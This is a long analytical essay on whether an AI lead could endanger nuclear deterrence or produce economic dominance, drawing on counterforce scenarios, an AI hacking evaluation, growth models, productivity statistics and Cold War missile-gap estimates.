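A counterforce strike targets an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) points out that military planners have long considered such strikes. These strikes have been hard to carry out because some weapons, especially those on submarines and mobile launchers, are difficult to find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make these weapons much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons might disable command systems very quickly.

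Pimpale makes the most detailed technical case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which is set in the mid-2030s. The AI in this scenario only has to make known but expensive technologies, such as surveillance satellites and space-based missile defence, cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers. It does not have to be superintelligent. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so an attacker that struck without warning would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missile defence would intercept any missiles that survived the strike.

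According to Pimpale, the United States was briefly able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s. In the 1980s it could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and a secret study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, it might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. A secure arsenal can evidently become less secure. But the United States didn't attack in either period, so these precedents are better evidence that a country can gain the ability to disarm a rival than that its leader would use it.

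AI might also give rivals less time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate. An OpenAI paper imagines AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. In that scenario, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of finding them would already be 50 years beyond where planners had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life.

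On Pimpale's own timetable, the scenario works only if the American AI lead grows a great deal. The breakout would take two to five years from the time a country had a sufficient lead, but Pimpale puts the American lead at about seven months. If that lag held, the follower would have AI as good as the leader's had been at the start 17 to 53 months before the strike force was ready. It could use that AI to hide its weapons better or to build a similar force. Chinese models have trailed by a steady margin, so there is little sign so far that the lead is growing that much.

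### If 95 per cent of the warheads are destroyed

In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads. The number that survive an attack is

survivors = warheads × (1 − share destroyed)

If an attack destroys 95 per cent of 600 warheads, 30 remain. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts argue that the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. They think few leaders would risk a first strike without complete certainty, and that AI cannot provide it.

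Some of the 30 warheads might not reach their targets. China keeps many of its warheads in storage, and some missiles would fail. The United States also has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of stopping a missile. If each surviving warhead were on its own missile, the United States could fire two interceptors at each of 14 missiles and one at each of the other 16.

| Defence against 30 surviving warheads | Expected number that get through |
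|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 44 interceptors, no decoys | 10 |
| 44 interceptors, four convincing decoys for each warhead | 25 |
| 300 interceptors, no decoys | 0.01 |

The last row shows why Pimpale calls missile defence the part that makes the whole scheme viable. If interceptors fail independently, assigning ten to each warhead leaves only about a 1 per cent chance that even one warhead gets through. But a decoy or software fault that defeats one interceptor could probably defeat all ten. Pimpale would have the attacker deploy thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, and a rival would have years to watch the deployment and design countermeasures.

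To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 600 warheads, an attacker with no defence against retaliation would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one, if the outcomes were independent. They would not be, since warheads share submarines and bases. A single missed Chinese submarine could have 12 missiles aboard.

"95 per cent effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean the attack would reliably leave about 30 warheads, or that it had a 95 per cent chance of leaving none and a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. Both average 30 surviving warheads, but a reckless leader might be tempted only by the second, so anyone who quotes such a figure should say which they mean.

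### Why an attacker could not be sure

An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view that this makes near-certainty of success extremely hard to reach, even if AI greatly improves the attacker's weapons. Fearon makes the same point about the number of steps. If an attack depended on 100 independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Better simulations might raise the attacker's estimate of its chances without making that estimate more reliable, because the attacker could not check the simulations against real attacks.

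The defender can also deliberately make the attacker's problem harder. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, Edward Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon at once may be beyond any computer. Decoys and other deception, probably aided by AI, can make it harder still. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence.

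Hacking a rival's nuclear command may be the most plausible of the proposed methods. Rodriguez notes that AI-targeted strikes couldn't destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed. Fearon replies that states already isolate much of this equipment from outside networks and could do so more thoroughly. Any disruption would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks.

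These replies are persuasive when both sides have time to adapt, but less so when the change is sudden. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that modifying strategic systems usually takes a very long time, and that it is unclear whether modifications could protect today's systems against weaknesses found by AI. It still says that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate. Developing a new class of submarine takes decades, but a government can send more of its existing submarines to sea or disperse its launchers far sooner. Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. These cheap measures would probably be enough unless the defender failed to notice the danger.

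The sceptics have the better case on present evidence. An attacker would need a long lead, a vast deployment that its rival did not counter, and near-certainty about something it could never test. The case for dominance would become stronger if AI research began to increase the lead in time as well as in capability.

False fears could be dangerous too. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack preventively because it fears a first strike that is actually impossible. Rendall and colleagues think such fears could make states quick to use force in a crisis, and that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. Horowitz similarly expects states to take more dangerous risks with AI if they are less confident that they can retaliate. An AI trained to detect missile attacks would have to learn largely from simulations,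 because there are so few real examples.

### Why hacking ability converts fastest

A state can copy a hacking model to thousands of computers as soon as it works, without building a factory. Military hackers still need targets, access and orders, but they can skip most of the procurement that slows down other weapons. A lead of a few months is therefore more useful in hacking than in submarines or missile defence.

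The best public evidence is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The British institute took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin gives these results:

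| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Its chief executive said the institute had expected the network to resist for much longer. At the median cost, 1,000 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would total about $168,000, which is very little for a government.

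The test was easier than a real attack on a defended network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that hacking ability has advanced quickly since April, but weak evidence of how models would perform against military networks with active defenders. It has almost no bearing on nuclear weapons isolated from the internet.

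It also doesn't show how long the American advantage will last, because the institute has not yet published Zero Energy results for other developers' models. In hacking, the best Chinese models have recently been four to seven months behind. If that gap holds, one of them should reach GPT-6 Astra's level between January and April 2027.

Patching can shorten the advantage further. If an attacker finds new flaws at a steady rate,

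usable flaws = flaws found per month × months until each is fixed

An attacker who finds ten software vulnerabilities a month has 30 to use if the defender takes three months to fix each one, but only one if the defender takes three days. Faster patching can therefore offset even a large improvement in attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk had changed for all of them. The agency wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

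Patching helps only with flaws that defenders know about, and old military equipment can be hard to update. But defenders can use AI to look for flaws too, and an attacker who uses a secret flaw risks revealing it. The leader may get one very damaging surprise attack, then quickly lose access. The attack would be decisive only if the leader gained something permanent before that happened.

Hacking could also make war less attractive. Fearon observes that commanders who suspect an enemy has penetrated their systems have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides worry about this, each has more reason not to start a war. The danger is greater if one side can clear its own networks while disabling the other's, because its conventional forces could then gain a large short-term advantage. Rendall and colleagues raise the related possibility that a state enters a confrontation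 without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems.

### What the cryptography discovery adds

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's post-quantum standards, which use newer encryption based on different mathematics.

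The cryptography research looks more like a possible strategic advantage than a test on a simulated network does, because a government that could read a rival's secrets might learn its plans and positions. But OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge what an attacker could read or how much effort it would take. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that a general collapse of cryptography is not imminent.

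The remedy is to switch to new encryption standards, which already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Governments with older equipment will probably take longer. Switching also can't protect messages that a rival recorded beforehand and may be able to decrypt later, so some of the advantage could remain after the switch.

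Two companies made such discoveries within months, which suggests that others could too, and the joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The most sensitive messages may not depend on the weakened mathematics. Fearon suggests protecting nuclear communications with printed tables of random codes as well as encryption. If the codes are truly random, stay secret and are used only once, no advance in mathematics can break them.

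### What would show that a lead had become decisive

The strongest evidence would be a demonstrated loss of second-strike survivability, meaning that a state could no longer count on retaliating after an attack. A country could test part of this by trying to track its own submarines for months while their crews used decoys and changed routes. Repeated success against crews who were free to adapt would be much stronger evidence than finding a submarine in a planned exercise. But the country still couldn't be sure it could track an enemy's submarines, and the results would almost certainly be secret.

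Outsiders are more likely to notice a rival's response. A government that believed it had lost its ability to retaliate might suddenly keep many more submarines at sea, disperse its mobile launchers in peacetime, or change who could order a launch. Suppose such changes had a 50% chance of appearing in a given year if the loss was real and a 5% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 10, provided no other crisis explained them. However, leaders can be wrong, and the same changes would begin to restore the rival's security.

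Ordinary nuclear expansion is much weaker evidence of a decisive AI advantage. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. If the chance of expansion continuing were 0.9 with a decisive AI advantage and 0.8 without one, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1.

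Budgets and demonstrations can also make a military lead look larger than it is. A budget for missile defence shows what a government intends to buy, and a successful interception shows that one system worked on one day. Evidence that thousands of deployed interceptors keep working against unfamiliar decoys would be much stronger. A drone display or a solved hacking test shows that a capability exists, but a claim of dominance needs evidence that armed forces can use it repeatedly against an enemy who responds.

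Announcements of superintelligence would be especially hard to interpret. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expects no equivalent signal for the first superintelligent AI. Spies might still provide evidence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* doubts that American companies could prevent China from tracking their projects. A country with a decisive advantage would try to hide it if it planned a surprise attack, but would advertise it if it wanted its rival to give in without a fight. A government without such an advantage might also claim to have one as a bluff.

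## Whether an AI lead becomes economic dominance

An AI lead that left a rival's nuclear weapons intact could still endanger the rival if it made the leader's economy far larger. A larger economy can pay for more weapons, allies and research. But this would create a window of vulnerability only if the relative size of the two economies changed too quickly for bargains, alliances and reform to keep up.

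American companies spent enormous sums on AI in 2026, but economists have found only a small effect on the country's productivity so far. An economic window would require growth several times faster than current figures show.

### Inventing a technology and using it

According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating the newest, fastest-growing industries. Its companies have a near-monopoly, and their profits pay for more research, more factories and eventually more military power. By this logic, the country best placed to gain from AI is the one with the best models and the most profitable AI companies.

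In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy, regardless of who invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions. Simple arithmetic supports this view. Doubling the output of an industry that makes up 3 per cent of the economy adds 3 per cent to total output, while a 10 per cent increase across industries that make up 80 per cent of the economy adds 8 per cent.

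Ding draws on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he credits Britain's success to the spread of machinery across many trades, helped by a large class of engineers, more than to its dominance of any one industry. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while American businesses used computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

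Japan is the most useful case, because leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States, but its failure to do so has other explanations. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to catch up and was unwilling to reform its economy. Ding replies that the challenge was real, because Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, and its GDP per head about 85 per cent. He puts China's GDP today at about 65 per cent of America's.

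That figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for purchasing power, China's economy is already larger than America's. Ding prefers to measure power by multiplying GDP by GDP per head, which gives the Japan of the early 1990s about 60 per cent of the American score and today's China only about 10 per cent. This measure helps avoid equating population with power, but few strategists would say that Japan, an American ally without nuclear weapons, was six times as powerful then as China is now.

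The two theories lead to different expectations about AI:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains most | The country whose companies sell the best models | The country whose ordinary businesses use AI best |
| What to watch | AI companies' profits and market share | Productivity in the industries that use AI |
| How long it takes | Years | Usually decades |
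| A seven-month lag in models | Could matter if the leader locks in customers | Hardly matters |
| Free models from a rival | Cut the leader's profits | Help every country that uses them |

Ding expects the United States to do better than China because it can more easily train the many engineers who fit AI into ordinary businesses. ChinaTalk summarises his earlier finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. Gul describes China as more concerned than the United States with practical uses of AI, which is compatible with Ding's view because a government can want wide adoption and still lack the people to carry it out.

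Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is hard to use in advance, because nobody can be sure which new technologies will prove general-purpose. This is less of a problem for AI than for most technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), accepts that AI already appears to have the defining features. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the harder question of whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. In Ding's cases, countries had to train a generation of engineers. If AI agents can do much of the work of installing AI, the delays in those cases may be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take.

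### How fast relative size can change

If one economy grows faster than another by a margin g, its relative size doubles in

years to double = ln 2 / g

where ln 2 is about 0.69 and a margin of 2 percentage points is 0.02. The last column below starts from a Chinese economy 65 per cent as large as America's and supposes that China is the faster.

| Growth margin | Relative size doubles in | Change after two years | China draws level in |
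|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 35 years | 4% | 22 years |
| 7 points | 10 years | 15% | 6 years |
| 20 points | 3.5 years | 49% | 2.2 years |

The 7-point margin is close to China's growth lead over America from 1990 to 2019. Kang puts China's growth in that period at 9.5 per cent a year, while American growth averaged about 2.5 per cent. This was one of the fastest sustained rises of any large economy, yet after three decades China's GDP was still only about two-thirds of America's.

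An international crisis lasts months, or at most a few years. With a 2-point margin in annual growth, the relative size of the two economies would change by 4 per cent in two years, which is less than the uncertainty in comparing them. An economic window on the timescale of a crisis therefore needs a margin nearer 20 points, almost three times the one China had during its boom. The United States would have to reach that margin without the advantage China had of copying methods that richer countries had already developed.

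### Could AI produce such growth?

Tom Davidson made the case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defining explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. At present a shortage of workers limits growth. A company that buys twice as many machines can't double its output unless it also finds people to run them. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could make more workers by building more chips and robots, then use what they produced to build still more. If output rises in proportion to capital, then

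growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Suppose a country invests 25 per cent of its output, each dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Its economy can grow by about 3 per cent a year. If AI workers raised the yield to a dollar, growth would reach 20 per cent, and better technology could push it higher.

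The result depends heavily on how long the capital lasts. AI chips become obsolete much faster than buildings. If a quarter of the capital had to be replaced each year, the same calculation would give no growth. To grow, the country would have to invest more or get far more out of each chip.

Work that AI can't do would limit economic growth, just as it limits the acceleration of AI research. If AI did half of all work at no cost, output could at most double, or grow by 7 per cent a year over ten years. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, output could rise tenfold, or by 26 per cent a year over the same period. Explosive growth would therefore depend on automating the hardest tasks, many of which are physical. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), reports that robots succeeded at 89 per cent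 of tasks in simulations but only 12 per cent in real households.

Businesses also take time to reorganise. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories got little benefit from electricity until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise warns that frictions delay the productivity gains from technological revolutions. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, but hospitals, builders and government offices still have to change how they work.

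Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts, a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time (4.6 per cent) by the average cost saving (14.4 per cent). The inputs are out of date because they came from studies of much weaker models, but the method still gives a sense of scale. If AI took over 40 per cent of tasks and halved their cost, the gain over the decade would be about 20 per cent, or roughly 2 per cent a year. That would be an extraordinary boom, but at that rate the leader would take about 35 years to double its relative size, even if the rival gained nothing from AI.

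If AI made the leader's economy grow faster, the follower's would probably speed up too. Suppose the leader's growth rose by 20 percentage points a year, and the follower's did the same seven months later. The leader's economy would end up about 12 per cent larger relative to the follower's than before, and the ratio would then stop changing. Explosive growth could upset the balance between the two countries only if the follower's growth failed to take off or the leader's kept accelerating. China's shortage of chips could hold back its growth, but its enormous manufacturing industry would help, because explosive growth would also need robots and power stations.

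AI models have improved since Davidson wrote, which makes explosive growth easier to imagine. But the argument for it requires AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, and economic data are a better test of that than benchmark scores.

### Investment, imports and share prices

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years and revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent. In that first estimate, business investment grew at a 12.7 per cent rate and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). These figures alone do not prove that AI was already making the country richer.

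GDP counts a data centre as output as it is built, whether or not the computers inside ever do anything useful. It also excludes production abroad. If an American company installs a $40,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $40,000, and GDP stays the same because imports are subtracted. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports made roughly equal and opposite contributions to growth in the quarter.

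Commentators who look at only one side of this account can reach opposite conclusions. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth. But the imported chips also added to investment, so buying them did not make the economy smaller. Some companies had hurried to import equipment before new tariffs took effect on 4 December. An earlier post, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), attributes most of the improvement over the previous quarter to a rise in inventories (goods companies have produced but not yet sold).

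AI spending can also displace other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, with builders in some places unable to find workers. Baker also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so it can double before a company has produced anything more. Shareholders may spend some of their gains, and that spending counts towards GDP, so a stock-market boom can look like a boom in output.

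Comparing investment is even less useful for predicting which country will benefit. Caixin's summary puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. That comparison leaves out Chinese state funds. It also measures the money invested rather than the return on it, so if American returns were poor, a larger ratio would mean only that more money had been wasted.

### Productivity and adoption

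Productivity is a better measure of conversion because it compares output with the hours worked to produce it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. It last grew faster in 2020, when the pandemic distorted the figures. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4 per cent, revised up from the figure in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

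The longer trend is more informative. American productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Even if AI had caused the entire 0.8-point improvement on the 2007 to 2019 rate, and China had gained nothing from AI, that improvement would take 87 years to double the size of America's economy relative to China's. Carollo and colleagues think that AI has contributed little to national productivity and that the recent improvement probably had earlier causes. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could have missed a change since then.

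The clearest sign that AI is producing economic gains comes from the American information sector, which includes software. Since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Programmers were among the first heavy users of AI, so a real effect should appear there first. But the sector makes up only about a twentieth of the economy, so even 10 extra points of productivity growth there would add only about half a point nationally. In manufacturing, which matters more for producing weapons, productivity fell slightly over the past year.

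China has no quarterly series as detailed as the American one. Its government usually reports output per worker once a year, and reported 4.9 per cent growth for 2024. That is faster than American growth, but China has grown faster for decades, so the figure is poor evidence about AI. An analyst would need to see Chinese productivity depart from its own trend in the industries that use AI most.

Surveys of AI adoption are easier to find but harder to interpret. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 88 per cent of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. At about the same time, the US Census Bureau found that roughly 10 per cent of American firms used it to produce goods or services. McKinsey counted any kind of use by the organisations that answered its survey. The Census Bureau asked about a narrower kind of use, and its sample was representative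 and made up mostly of small firms. Carollo and colleagues say that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Some surveys of AI use leave out non-users. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies used AI agents at least moderately, but the survey covered only companies that had already adopted AI. If 20 per cent of all companies had adopted AI, about 5 per cent of all companies would be using agents at that level. Official targets can also overstate use. China's "AI Plus" plan aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027, and a government could meet that target with products that people rarely use.

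Industrial robots are easier to count. The International Federation of Robotics recorded about 295,000 installations in China in 2024, more than half of the world's total, and about 34,000 in the United States. These figures are evidence against the view that China is bad at spreading technology, at least in its factories. But most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figures are better evidence of China's capacity to automate than of an advantage in AI.

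### AI companies' revenue and the use of Chinese models

American companies that build AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, according to Carollo and colleagues. Gross output counts all sales, including the cost of what a company buys from others. If a company sells $100 of AI services and pays $70 for rented computers, its gross output is $100, but it adds only $30 of value.

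Revenue can also grow because a company sells below cost. OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. A young company may be paying for research that will earn money later, so a loss doesn't prove that its product has no value. But if investors cover part of the price, sales overstate what customers would pay without the subsidy. Rising revenue would be much better evidence that an AI lead is becoming economic dominance if it continued after prices covered costs, and if customers were producing more.

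Foreigners make heavy use of Chinese open-weight models. Gul reports that within a year of its launch, Xiaomi's MiMo series accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of the marketplace's weekly tokens over a year ending in late 2025, and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks.

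OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, so its data probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. The data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. A cheap model that processes 10 trillion tokens at 50 cents per million earns $5 million, while an expensive one that processes 2 trillion at $10 per million earns $20 million.

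Heavy foreign use of free Chinese models gives China less economic power than it seems to. When an American manufacturer runs one on its own computers, it gets the productivity gain, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing. In Ding's theory, that helps the United States. Free models can still hurt American AI companies by forcing them to cut prices, which makes it harder for the United States to dominate through the profits of a leading sector. They could also give China influence over technical standards, or make foreign companies dependent on Chinese updates. But those companies would be less dependent than customers of a supplier that could switch off its service, because they already have the weights.

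### What would show conversion

The best evidence would be a lasting productivity gap between the two countries in the industries that use AI most. Industries differ for many reasons, and so do countries, so the comparison should remove both kinds of difference:

AI advantage = (US heavy users − US light users) − (Chinese heavy users − Chinese light users)

Each term is the yearly productivity growth of a group of industries. Suppose American industries that use AI heavily grow by 6 per cent and the others by 2 per cent, while the Chinese figures are 5 and 4 per cent. The American difference is 4 points and the Chinese difference is 1, so the American advantage is 3 points. Analysts should group industries by how much work AI does in them, and should count AI developers separately so that they don't mistake a boom in selling AI for a boom in using it. The advantage should also last several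 years, since revisions alone can change a year's figure by 0.3 points.

Even a clear result could fall far short of dominance. If the heavy users made up 20 per cent of the economy, a 3-point advantage would add 0.6 points to national growth, and America's relative size would take more than a century to double. Industries making up half the economy would need a 40-point advantage to give the whole economy a 20-point margin.

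The calculation should also allow for the damage AI does. Jackson argues that countries compete over net benefits, after subtracting the harm from accidents, attacks and disruption. If AI raised the leader's output by 3 per cent but caused losses of 2 per cent, a slower adopter that gained 2 per cent and lost 0.5 per cent would have the larger net gain. Output figures reflect some of these losses, such as those from factory shutdowns, but can count repairs as production.

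Company statements are much weaker evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effect on productivity isn't clear in national data. Managers have reason to credit AI whether or not it helped. If these mentions had a 95% chance of increasing when AI was raising productivity substantially and an 80% chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2.

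Explosive growth would be easy to detect. The leader's output, excluding AI investment and inventory changes, would have to rise by more than 10 per cent a year for several quarters, and ordinary industries such as construction and manufacturing would have to share in this growth. Hours worked would also have to grow much more slowly than output, because the argument for explosive growth is that machines could do work that would otherwise require more people.

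## Weighing the evidence before acting on it

Twice during the Cold War, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union had gained, or would soon gain, a dangerous advantage in nuclear missiles. The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 turned out not to exist. The "window of vulnerability" of about 1976 to 1983 rested on a Soviet advantage in land-based missiles, but American submarines and bombers kept it from being decisive. Declassified estimates show what officials expected, why, and what changed their minds.

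A government can't wait for the archives to open before judging whether a claimed AI window of vulnerability is genuine. It needs a way to combine uncertain evidence and a rule for how certain it must be before choosing each possible response.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead between continents. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the Soviets would have their first ten intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. Analysts had good reason to take Soviet missiles seriously, because Soviet crews had fired at least 300 shorter-range ones since 1953. But the evidence of an ICBM came mainly from four launches at a new test range, two of which had put satellites into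 orbit.

Later forecasts were lower but still alarming. The table combines figures from three intelligence estimates and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date and source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960, majority of agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Early 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | 150 | 400 |
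| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, majority of agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | 250 |

Analysts had few direct observations, so they reasoned from what Soviet leaders would want. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from early 1960, based its forecast partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple American bomber bases. That August, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* conceded that the results of such calculations varied too much to be reliable. Analysts also couldn't positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were setting aside this negative evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

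A rough calculation supports him. Suppose each Soviet complex held eight launchers, and American analysts had searched a fifth of the likely territory by then (an invented figure). A force of 150 launchers would need about 19 complexes, and the chance of missing them all would be 0.8 to the power 19, or 1.4 per cent. For a force of 50, which would need about six complexes, the chance would be 26 per cent. Finding nothing would therefore be about 18 times as likely if the lower figure were right. This assumes that the analysts would recognise a complex if they saw one, and that the Soviet Union hadn't hidden its complexes where they couldn't look.

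The forecasts also matched the interests of the agencies that made them. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs and wanted more of both, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Politicians had a stake too, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. None of this proves dishonesty, and the Air Force's intelligence chief argued openly that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would not settle for deterrence.

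In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, about a tenth of what most agencies had forecast 19 months earlier. Censors removed the passages on sources from the published text, but the military writer John Gresham credits Corona, along with other intelligence, with making the estimates credible.

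The analysts now concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Earlier forecasters had used Soviet capacity to build missiles as a guide to how many the Soviet Union would build. The new information also confirmed some 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, so it didn't make every threat look smaller. A later estimate published by the State Department projected 205 to 235 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964. The Air Force had once forecast 880 for that date.

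### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-18 and SS-19, large ICBMs that each carried several warheads. Many American strategists argued that these missiles could soon destroy nearly all of America's ICBMs in their silos. In their view, the president would then have to give in or attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union could attack American cities in return. They expected the danger to last until the United States had a new missile that could survive an attack.

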